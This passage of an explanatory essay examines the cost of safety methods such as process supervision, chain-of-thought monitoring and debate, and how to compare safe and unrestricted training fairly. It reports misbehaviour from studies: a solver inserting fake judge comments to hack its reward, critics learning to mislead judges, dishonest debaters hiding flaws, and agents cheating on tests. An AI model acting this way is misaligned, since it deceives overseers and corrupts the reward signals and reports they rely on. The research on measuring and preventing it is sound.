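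How much of a disadvantage it is to reward the reasoning will depend on the subject. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout. A developer can reward results by measuring the chip's area and power consumption, but rewarding the process, called process supervision, takes detailed expert knowledge. The researchers conclude that process supervision can be competitive in general only if people come to understand more, perhaps with help from AI systems that debate each other.

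*BioPRM* (2026) tested step labels on protocols for biology experiments. Its process-trained judge scored 93.5 per cent on average precision, compared with 91.8 per cent for an outcome-trained judge. Average precision measures how well a score separates the two classes of protocol. The advantage is smaller than in the OpenAI experiment. The process-trained judge found 70 per cent of the faulty steps and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the sound ones.

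However, step judges may not transfer well between subjects. On the same test, *BioPRM* scored 84.2 per cent for individual steps, while *VersaPRM*, a judge trained on several subjects, scored 35.1. A developer might have to pay for new labels in every specialised field. *BioPRM*'s experiment also tested only how well a judge assesses protocols, not whether a model trained with that judge would write better ones.

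### The price of readable reasoning

A developer can instead reward only outcomes and have a second model read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can predict what the first model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured it with 13 evaluations and found that monitors did much better when they read a model's reasoning than when they read only its actions and answers.

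Keeping reasoning readable involves a tradeoff because a larger model can do more of its reasoning inside the network, without writing it down. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The monitorability tax is what a developer gives up by using the small model.

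OpenAI describes this tax both as extra inference compute and as lost capability. Suppose the large model solves 70 tasks with one unit of compute and the small model needs three units to solve as many. The tax is then 200 per cent more compute. If the large model would solve 73 tasks with three units, the tax at equal compute is three tasks. OpenAI found that accepting a slight loss of capability could bring much more monitorability.

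The real tax may be larger for some users, because OpenAI didn't count the extra time they would wait for an answer. It also trained each model only once, and one model's monitorability was very different from the others'. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects as the training, so the trade-off could differ in other subjects.

Rewarding outcomes doesn't by itself seem to make reasoning unreadable. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability can even rise as a by-product of training on answers that a program can check. But training with longer contexts may reduce this gain even when it improves performance, so a developer might have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable.

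Monitoring also adds less overhead if the developer saves some of it for suspicious cases. OpenAI found that it could monitor a model more easily by asking follow-up questions about its answer and reading the reasoning the model wrote in response. A developer can do this only when an answer looks suspicious. In a later post, OpenAI promised to include monitorability results in the safety reports for its future frontier reasoning models, as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

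*DeepSeek-R1* reports that rewarding a simpler kind of readability slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The developers say they kept it because people preferred readable reasoning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9, but 71.5 on GPQA, compared with 75.8. DeepSeek changed much else between the two models, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the language reward.

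Process supervision may also conflict with monitoring. OpenAI's case for monitoring depends partly on not punishing the model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, but process supervision bases rewards on that text. Uesato and colleagues point out that written steps need not match the computation inside the network, so process supervision could make the steps look better without making them a more accurate record of that computation. A developer who adopted it could therefore lose some of the value of monitoring, and solve rates would not reveal the loss.

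## Can debate train a model as capable as one trained without it?

MONA and process supervision reward only what an overseer can recognise as good. Debate adds a second model that looks for mistakes, to help the overseer recognise more. If this works, a developer could reward good answers that no person could check alone.

### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to compete in a zero-sum game. Both copies answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and reinforcement learning rewards the winner. After training, the developer can use the first answer and skip the debate, so the method need not make the model more expensive to run.

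A small version of one of their examples shows why a weak judge might be able to follow strong debaters. The question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is 6, but one debater, Alice, says 7. She must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two numbers have to add up to 7, so at least one of them is wrong. The other debater, Bob, challenges a half she got wrong, and Alice has to split it again.

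| Alice's claim | Alice's figures for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check Alice's addition and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. With a million numbers, the dispute would take 20 rounds instead of 4. If Alice had said 6, every later figure could have been true as well, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

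Debate may narrow everyday questions in a similar way. Asked where someone should go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The result now depends on whether the passport will arrive in time, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

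The case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, the debaters will end up about as strong as a model trained with no safety measures. In Go, for example, two debaters could argue about a move as baffling as AlphaGo's Move 37 by playing out the rest of the game, and a beginner could judge the debate by counting the final score.

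### What the complexity results promise

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, provides some support for this hope. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the program checks a single model's answers, it can supervise problems in NP, the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution. If it instead judges a debate in which both sides play perfectly, it can supervise problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

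In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people about tricky physics questions. The dishonest debater often escaped by making an ambiguous statement and later claiming to have meant whatever was most convenient. They therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been said since then, so a liar must either settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

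Hubinger saw this as a strong theoretical argument that debate is performance-competitive, especially because the corresponding results for two rival proposals reached only NP. But no real model is arbitrarily strong, even at the limit of training, so Hubinger warned that the difference between NP and NEXP might be very small in practice. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* adds that debate reaches a smaller class if one drops the assumption of perfect play and counts only problems that a person can verify. The results also don't show how much training a model needs before honest arguments start to win.

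### Debaters with limited computation

In the example, Bob knew which half to challenge only by counting the primes in it. Counting primes is easy up to 16, but no computer could count them up to a number hundreds of digits long. The honest side could then run out of time and lose to a liar.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions of debate that limit the honest side's work. In the simplest, which uses cross-examination, one debater writes out a whole argument, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly more than solving the problem takes, even if the opponent has unlimited computation. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the argument's length, so people could check a fixed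 number of sentences to supervise a model that writes contracts of any length.

Since people disagree, another version makes debaters predict human judgements. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, a debater might leave out a study and predict that three quarters of raters would find it flawed. If the opponent challenges this, raters vote, and the first debater wins if the prediction was close enough. The number of ratings stays fixed as long as small errors in individual judgements can't add up to a large change in the result. But with the constants in the published protocol, settling one challenge could still take millions of ratings, so a developer can't use the theorem to estimate a labelling budget.

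Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that a person with enough time could check the entire argument. A very capable model might solve some problems in ways that no such argument can capture, and a developer who relied on debate would have to give up those solutions.

A dishonest debater may also make an argument in which neither side can find the flaw. Suppose Alice divides a case into 100 parts, one of which is false, but neither debater can tell which. If Bob has to challenge a single part, he will probably pick a true one and lose. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob instead estimates the probability that each part is true. Suppose he gives each part a 99 per cent chance and the conclusion needs all of them. Treating the parts as independent, the conclusion has only about a 37 per cent chance of holding. Alice can gain little by disputing these estimates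 without knowing which part is false.

With this change, an honest debater needs only about as much computation as a dishonest one. The guarantee depends on stability assumptions, roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Honest arguments that rely on many uncertain parts may not meet these assumptions, so the protocol could reject some good answers.

Early work on whether models can learn from such games is not encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that learning can be worse when debaters compete than when they cooperate. It also finds that slightly unreliable judge feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately,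 a serious problem for a method designed to work with weak judges.

### Better judges and better models

Most experiments on debate have measured how often the judge reaches the right verdict. A competitiveness argument needs to show how good the trained model's answers are, and those don't always improve when the judge's verdicts do.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a harsh judge accepts 20 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Only 57.5 per cent of the verdicts are correct, but right answers earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training can still improve the model. Now suppose another judge is correct 95 per cent of the time but accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. Training may teach the model to use the phrase every time, despite the judge's high accuracy beforehand.

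In early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In the set-up Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Michael treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF.

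In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models write several arguments and kept the most persuasive. The harder they selected for persuasiveness, the more accurate the judges became in debates and the less accurate in consultancies. This is weak evidence that training debaters to win would favour the truth, because they selected arguments rather than training the debaters.

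The advantage was smaller when the judge could see all the evidence. In such cases, a 2024 study of mathematics, coding and logic led by Zachary Kenton found little or no gain over consultancy, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on coding problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote and criticised answers and the weaker one judged them. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two.

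The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarising them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds results for mathematics and concludes that the judge must be above some threshold of capability. A developer therefore can't save money on debate by choosing an arbitrarily weak judge.

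*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training the debaters made judges more accurate. Earlier attempts at such training had produced no significant gain. But the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

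### Models trained with debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured the trained model directly. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces human raters. The researchers trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the trained model solved each problem, another criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

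| What determined the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy fell |
| The judge after reading a critic's reply | 74.7% | accuracy held steady |
| The true answers | 77.3% | accuracy held steady |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. The difference later in training mattered more. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and was doing so in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, and might end up with a model with accuracy well below 72.6 per cent.

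Whether these results amount to a negative alignment tax depends on the task. In mathematics, a developer can usually reward true answers, and debate scored 2.6 points below that benchmark. On tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research, an unrestricted developer would probably use a judge too, and debate might do better, though that developer could also pay for a stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues didn't test such tasks, and they warn that it may be much harder there for a model judge to distinguish sound reasoning from persuasive nonsense.

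The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers combined four debate runs with slightly different settings and three runs with the judge alone, but trained on the true answers only once. They also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

Debate worked only with a limit on the length of the critic's replies. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that without one, the critic learned to fool the judge and accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, the critic quibbled over wording and sometimes wrote in capitals. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because they discard the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent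 experiment in which the critic learned to mislead the judge while the solver's answers became more accurate, much as in the example of the harsh judge.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied whether the critic needs training. Its researchers imitated the effect of training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those that the judge scored highest. On coding problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic corrected this. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no clear difference. If this also held in real training, a developer could use a fixed model as the critic and avoid much of the expense.

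Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary training runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic. The results may differ because reinforcement learning can exploit weaknesses that choosing among existing solutions rarely exposes, as it does with process reward models. Kenton and colleagues' result should count for more in a claim about training, because it comes from actual training.

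Arcadia Alignment also tested a solver without a critic, giving it enough extra thinking to match the length of the debates. Debate still did better on coding problems and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on formal proofs. The tests used only 28 problems, so they give little evidence of how common each result is. But they show that debate can improve accuracy and still be a worse use of computation than letting the solver think longer.

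### What debate costs

The drawbacks of debate are mainly in training. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate took more steps to reach its highest accuracy. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. The solver and critic also shared the same weights, so learning one role could interfere with learning the other. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory needed for the trained models. Irving and colleagues had similarly worried in 2018 that a model might need more capacity to argue for an answer than to know it, but they hoped that practice in finding objections would also make the model think better.

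Longer debates take more work to generate and judge, but they can compensate for a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved without a rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals didn't help judges assess finished answers, so most of the benefit of debate may come from a single criticism.

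Human verdicts would be much more expensive, and waiting for people to decide each debate would greatly reduce the amount of training data. Hubinger noted that programs had learned Go and video games by playing against themselves, which suggests that debate could train models efficiently, but those games needed no human judge. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the judges' decisions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, while people write the rules and audit the results. Using a model as the judge removes most of the labelling cost, but any weakness in that model then affects all of training.

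Some knowledge may be too hard to argue for. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to persuade the judge of the truth, whether the solver was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although a critic trained to give its own verdict learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model trained with debate may therefore gain nothing from knowledge that it can't get across to the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, and that waiting for explainable ones could preserve most of the value if the delay is acceptable. It may not be acceptable to a developer with a close rival.

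### What the safety case assumes about training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer could argue that debate had produced an honest model. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument assumes that debate supplies a reward signal that people can trust. It also assumes that training gets close enough to the best way of playing the debate game (convergence), that the model tries good arguments often enough for training to reinforce them (exploration), and that dishonest debaters can't win with arguments whose flaws nobody can find (obfuscated arguments).

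These assumptions could make debate more expensive, because a developer might have to continue training after the model was capable enough to sell. Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of convergence by matching solvers against critics from different points in training. Neither side clearly improved after about 40 per cent of the training steps, but accuracy levelled off at about the same time, below what training on the true answers achieved. The debaters apparently stopped improving before reaching the best play, and Kenton and colleagues don't yet know why.

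## How would a fair comparison with the unrestricted method be run?

A fair comparison trains the same pretrained model with and without the safety restriction, using the same resources each time. Few of the experiments described so far come close to this. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on true answers as a benchmark for debate, but only once. In the MONA experiments, the ordinary agent had to keep a flawed reward that a developer might have noticed and fixed.

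### Equal resources for both arms

Extra training can change scores as much as a safety restriction might. The coding company Cognition made its model SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning for coding. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), this raised the score from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent on one coding test and from 68.5 to 73.0 per cent on another. Such extra training would hide a 5-point loss from the restriction if only the safe arm got it, or make a harmless restriction appear to lower scores by 5 points if only the unrestricted arm did.

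Unequal tuning has the same effect. Developers usually try several settings, such as the size of each training step, and keep the best result. If final scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 settings will on average score about 3.7 points above the mean, and the best of three only about 1.7. A team that tries 20 settings for its own safe method and three for the baseline can therefore hide an alignment tax of 2 points. A sceptic who runs an unfamiliar safe method with standard settings can just as easily report a tax that better tuning would remove. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* lists optimiser settings among the possible causes of the alignment tax, so better tuning might remove part of the published losses. One remedy is to give each method to a team that wants it to win, allow both teams the same number of trial runs, and let both fix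 any flaws they find in their rewards.

Both methods should get the same total budget, and that budget should include oversight. If overseers use a fifth of the safe method's computation, the unrestricted method should be allowed to use that fifth for more training. If step labels for the safe method cost a million dollars, the unrestricted method should get a million dollars for whatever data helps it most. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of training steps can also help explain why one falls behind, but a developer needs to know how they compare for the same money.

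The finished models also need to be tested under the same conditions. An agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores on one coding benchmark rose significantly when the research group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text. Companies' own tables often mix conditions. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model's coding score at a very high effort setting and that of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium one.

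Some commercial models already come in nearly matched pairs. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same base model and removed some of the safeguards from Mythos, which only selected partners can use. For the later 5.2 versions, Anthropic gives scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos on a test of scientific research. If the later pair differs in the same way, the safeguards lower the score on that test by only 0.7 percentage points. But Fable's safeguards send flagged requests to weaker models, so comparing the pair can't show how much a restriction on training would lower performance.

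### Scoring the work instead of the reward

Researchers should score both agents on tests that neither could see or influence, since the ordinary agent in the MONA experiments earned more training reward but did worse work. Graders shouldn't know which agent produced an answer, and they should count cheating as failure. If an unrestricted agent passes 70 of 100 tests but cheats on 12 of those 70, it has solved 58, fewer than a safe agent that honestly solves 60.

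Making cheating difficult is better still. Epoch AI cuts off network access during its coding tests and deletes the later history of each program, where a model could otherwise find the human solution. The safe arm also has to run with exactly the settings researchers used when they measured its safety.

### What a score gap costs

A gap of 3 points means little to a company until somebody puts a price on it. Leike's method asks how much extra inference compute the safe model needs to match the baseline:

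tax = (safe model's compute per task ÷ baseline's compute per task) − 1

In the example from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the safe model makes four attempts on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest. That averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 attempts per task, so the tax is 30 per cent, not 40.

That figure applies only if the developer knows which tasks need more attempts and can identify the best attempt without using extra resources. If another model chooses the best attempt, its computation should count toward the tax.

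Besides making more attempts, a model can use extra compute to think for longer, and its score often rises by a roughly steady amount each time the compute doubles. If each doubling adds 5 points, a safely trained model that trails by 3 points needs 2^(3/5) ≈ 1.52 times the compute to catch up. A task that costs the unrestricted developer $10 in computation would then cost the developer using the safe method about $15.20.

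This conversion magnifies small errors. If the true gap could be anything from 1 to 5 points, the tax could be anything from 15 to 100 per cent. The tax also depends on how many points each doubling of compute adds, which usually falls as scores rise. If a doubling adds only 2 points at the level where the safe model has to catch up, the same 3-point gap implies a tax of 183 per cent. Researchers should therefore run the safe model at several levels of compute and read the tax off the measured curve.

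Sometimes the safe agent's curve levels off before it reaches the unrestricted agent's score. Suppose the unrestricted agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, while the safe agent solves 60 with the same compute, 64 with four times as much, and 66 with either 16 or 64 times as much. Reporting only that the tax exceeds 6,300 per cent would be accurate, but it would suggest that enough extra compute would close the gap. A more useful report would give the level at which the safe agent stopped improving, the most compute anyone tried, the tasks that only the unrestricted agent solved, and the price of getting those tasks done another way, such as by hiring people. Researchers can also reduce the unrestricted agent's compute until it too solves only 66 tasks. If that happens at half the usual amount, the restriction is equivalent to losing about one doubling of compute on the tasks that both agents can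 do.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose researchers give the unrestricted agent 100 tasks and the safe agent 100 others, and the agents solve 70 and 60 respectively. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14 per cent of the time. The difference is therefore not significant by the usual 5 per cent rule, but that doesn't show that the safe agent performs as well. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from the safe agent doing 3 percentage points better to it doing 23 points worse.

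*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result can mean either that two methods perform equally or that there was too little data to detect a difference. Anyone who wanted to find no performance loss from the safe method could therefore run a test too small to detect one. Readers of AI research often can't check for this. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

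A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Drug companies use it to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one, and the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) explains how. Before seeing any results, the researchers fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would still count as competitive. The safe method passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from a half-point gain to a 2.5-point loss passes. An interval from a 3-point gain to a 5-point loss has the same centre but is inconclusive. A method whose loss certainly lies between 1.5 and 2.5 points also passes, even though it is worse, because the researchers had agreed to accept a loss of that size.

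The choice of margin therefore matters a lot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends tying it to something practical, such as an energy budget, instead of a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, uses a margin of 2 points but advises a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review. For a competitiveness argument, the margin could be based on the price of compute. If a developer can afford 50 per cent more inference compute, and each doubling of compute adds 5 points, the margin is 5 × log₂ 1.5, or about 2.9 points.

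If the tasks are so easy that every model solves them, or so hard that none does, a bad method will look as good as any other. Researchers can guard against this by including a model they know to be worse, such as one trained with the unrestricted method but stopped early. If the test can't detect that this model is worse, its result for the safe method can't be trusted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method for comparing models that included such controls and also compared a model with itself. The self-comparison is needed because, as *evalci* (2026) points out, when a model is tested twice, its results can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

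### How many tasks it takes

The number of tasks depends on the margin and on how much the results vary:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × variance ÷ margin²

Here z_α sets the risk of passing a method whose true loss is as large as the margin, and is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk. Similarly, z_β sets the power of the test, which is the chance of passing a method that is truly as good as the baseline, and is 0.842 for a power of 80 per cent. When a model succeeds about half the time, the variance of one result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the difference between two independent results has a variance of 0.5. With a margin of 3 points, n = 6.18 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03², or about 3,400 tasks for each arm.

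Giving both arms the same tasks reduces this number. Tasks that both models solve or both fail cancel out in the comparison, so the variance of the difference is roughly the share of tasks that exactly one model solves. Two unrelated models that each succeed half the time would disagree on half the tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference was usually close to the variance of a single model. For models that succeed half the time, that means disagreeing on a quarter of tasks, and about 1,700 shared tasks would be enough. Two arms that began as the same model might agree even more often.

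| Design | True loss | Margin | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | none | 3 points | 3,400 per arm |
| Shared tasks, arms disagree on a quarter | none | 3 points | 1,700 |
| Shared tasks, arms disagree on a tenth | none | 3 points | 690 |
| Separate tasks | 1 point | 3 points | 7,700 per arm |
| Separate tasks | none | 1 point | 31,000 per arm |

Repeated attempts at each task also help, because much of the variation comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Extra attempts are usually much easier to get than new tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a comparison on separate tasks to detect the difference. Pairing their results on the same tasks lowers this to 8 points, and pairing results averaged over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

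The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Twenty bugs in the same program are not, because a model that understands the program may fix them all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the standard error on one reading test tripled when related questions were grouped in the calculation, which is the same loss of precision as dropping eight ninths of the questions.

Many existing tests are too small to show that two methods are equivalent within a narrow margin. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), which compares ways to recognise emotions in text, set a margin of 2 points. It reports that even if two systems had scored exactly the same, the data could have shown equivalence only within 2.3 to 2.9 points. A reliable test would have needed four to seven times as much data.

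### Benchmarks that have worn out

A large test is no use if its tasks no longer separate good models from better ones. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real bugs in open-source programs, and developers quoted scores on it for years. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so each had probably seen those tasks in training.

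Memorised answers and faulty tests can hide a safe method's loss in performance even when both arms share a pretrained model and so have memorised the same answers. Suppose both arms remember the answers to 200 of the 500 tasks, and faulty tests make another 80 impossible for either. Only the remaining 220 tasks can show a difference between the arms. If the safe arm solves 22 fewer of those, a gap of 10 percentage points on these tasks, the overall scores differ by only 4.4 points.

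FrontierCode, a newer test from Cognition, measures whether a program's maintainers would accept a model's changes (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task on the second version. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero. Some requirements, such as fixing the same fault wherever else it occurs, are unstated, but a good engineer would infer them.

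The new version separates some models much more than the previous one did. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Meta's Muse Wonder grew from 7.6 points to 21.2, but SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3, the model it came from, grew only from 5.8 to 6.2. The larger gaps may therefore partly reflect different skills that the new tasks require, as well as the old tasks having become less able to distinguish models.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what customers pay for. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game design and data analysis, 230 of which are kept private so that models can't train on them. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as readily as the professional's, because work could satisfy a detailed checklist and still be unprofessional. The best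 agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025.

| Model, late 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% |

These scores from Anthropic show how much the choice of test can matter. Fable leads Opus by 3.6 points on coding and by 20 on freelance work. If Opus were the safely trained model and Fable the unrestricted one, the loss in performance from safe training would look modest on the coding test and severe on the freelance test.

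Neither test would be enough by itself. With 230 projects, one attempt at each and success rates near 40 per cent, the Remote Labor Index could reliably confirm non-inferiority only with a margin of about 8 points or more. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve dealing with people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's place in search results. A method that ignores later outcomes might fall furthest behind the unrestricted method on these excluded projects.

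### Long tasks and rare successes

A restriction that does little harm on short tasks may do a lot of harm on long ones. Suppose the unrestricted agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the safe agent 98.5 per cent, and neither can recover from a mistake. The unrestricted agent would then complete 90 per cent of ten-step tasks and the safe agent 86 per cent. On 200-step tasks, their success rates would fall to 13 and 5 per cent. Anthropic said that Fable 5's lead over other models grew on long, complex tasks, according to The Decoder. A fair comparison should therefore report results by task length and include enough long tasks to support a conclusion about them.

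An average success rate can also hide failures on the most valuable projects. The median project in the Remote Labor Index was worth $200, but some were worth over $10,000, and the total was about $144,000. An agent that failed two $10,000 projects in such a collection would lose less than 1 percentage point from its success rate but about 14 per cent of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate the dollars an agent earns, which would reveal the loss.

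The most valuable results may be too rare for an ordinary benchmark to measure. An unrestricted agent might find a new drug or prove an important theorem once in hundreds of attempts, perhaps by a strategy like AlphaGo's Move 37 that no overseer would have approved. Wang observes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But most attempts fail, and a safe agent that fails 300 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 1 per cent. Researchers could set aside a list of unsolved problems whose solutions are easy to check, give both agents the same large number of attempts, and report every success separately from the average.

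Adding tests for all these purposes creates a statistical problem. Suppose a safe method is exactly as good as the baseline and has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests. It will pass all ten only 11 per cent of the time. But if one pass were enough, a much worse method might succeed by luck. The researchers should say in advance which result decides the comparison and use the others to locate any loss in performance.

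### Repeating the training

Adding more tasks measures two particular models more accurately, but a developer wants to compare the methods that trained them. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Wang compared models that differed only in their seeds. On one test they differed significantly more often than the sampling of questions would explain, and on another less often, so it isn't safe to assume that seeds don't matter.

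Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per method, the difference between the methods has a standard error of 2.8 points, however many tasks the researchers test on. To test a 3-point margin with 80 per cent power, they would need at least six runs per method. Farquhar and colleagues ran ten seeds per method in the MONA coding experiment, but few companies would train their largest model a dozen times. Researchers could do most of the repeat runs on small models, but would then have to argue separately that the result extends to large ones.

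A different organisation has to repeat the work, choosing its own tasks and tuning each arm itself, because rerunning the experiment with new seeds doesn't correct a bias in how the first researchers tuned the arms or chose the tasks. The second team would need the code, the settings, the number of trial runs behind each arm, and the result of every attempt at every task. Wang asks benchmark builders to release such question-level results so that outsiders can calculate paired differences, which they can't get from two average scores. If the second team finds a much larger tax, the detailed records should help both teams work out whether the safe method was harder to tune or the first baseline was too weak.

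## Why should a small cost today stay small for stronger models?

A repeated comparison covers only the models that exist when researchers run it, but developers also need to know how many resources a safe method will require with stronger ones. In 2017 Christiano proposed that an alignment method should count as successful if the share of resources that goes to alignment falls towards zero as systems become more powerful.

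Suppose alignment costs grow as total cost, C, to the power 0.8. The share is then proportional to

C^0.8 ÷ C = C^−0.2

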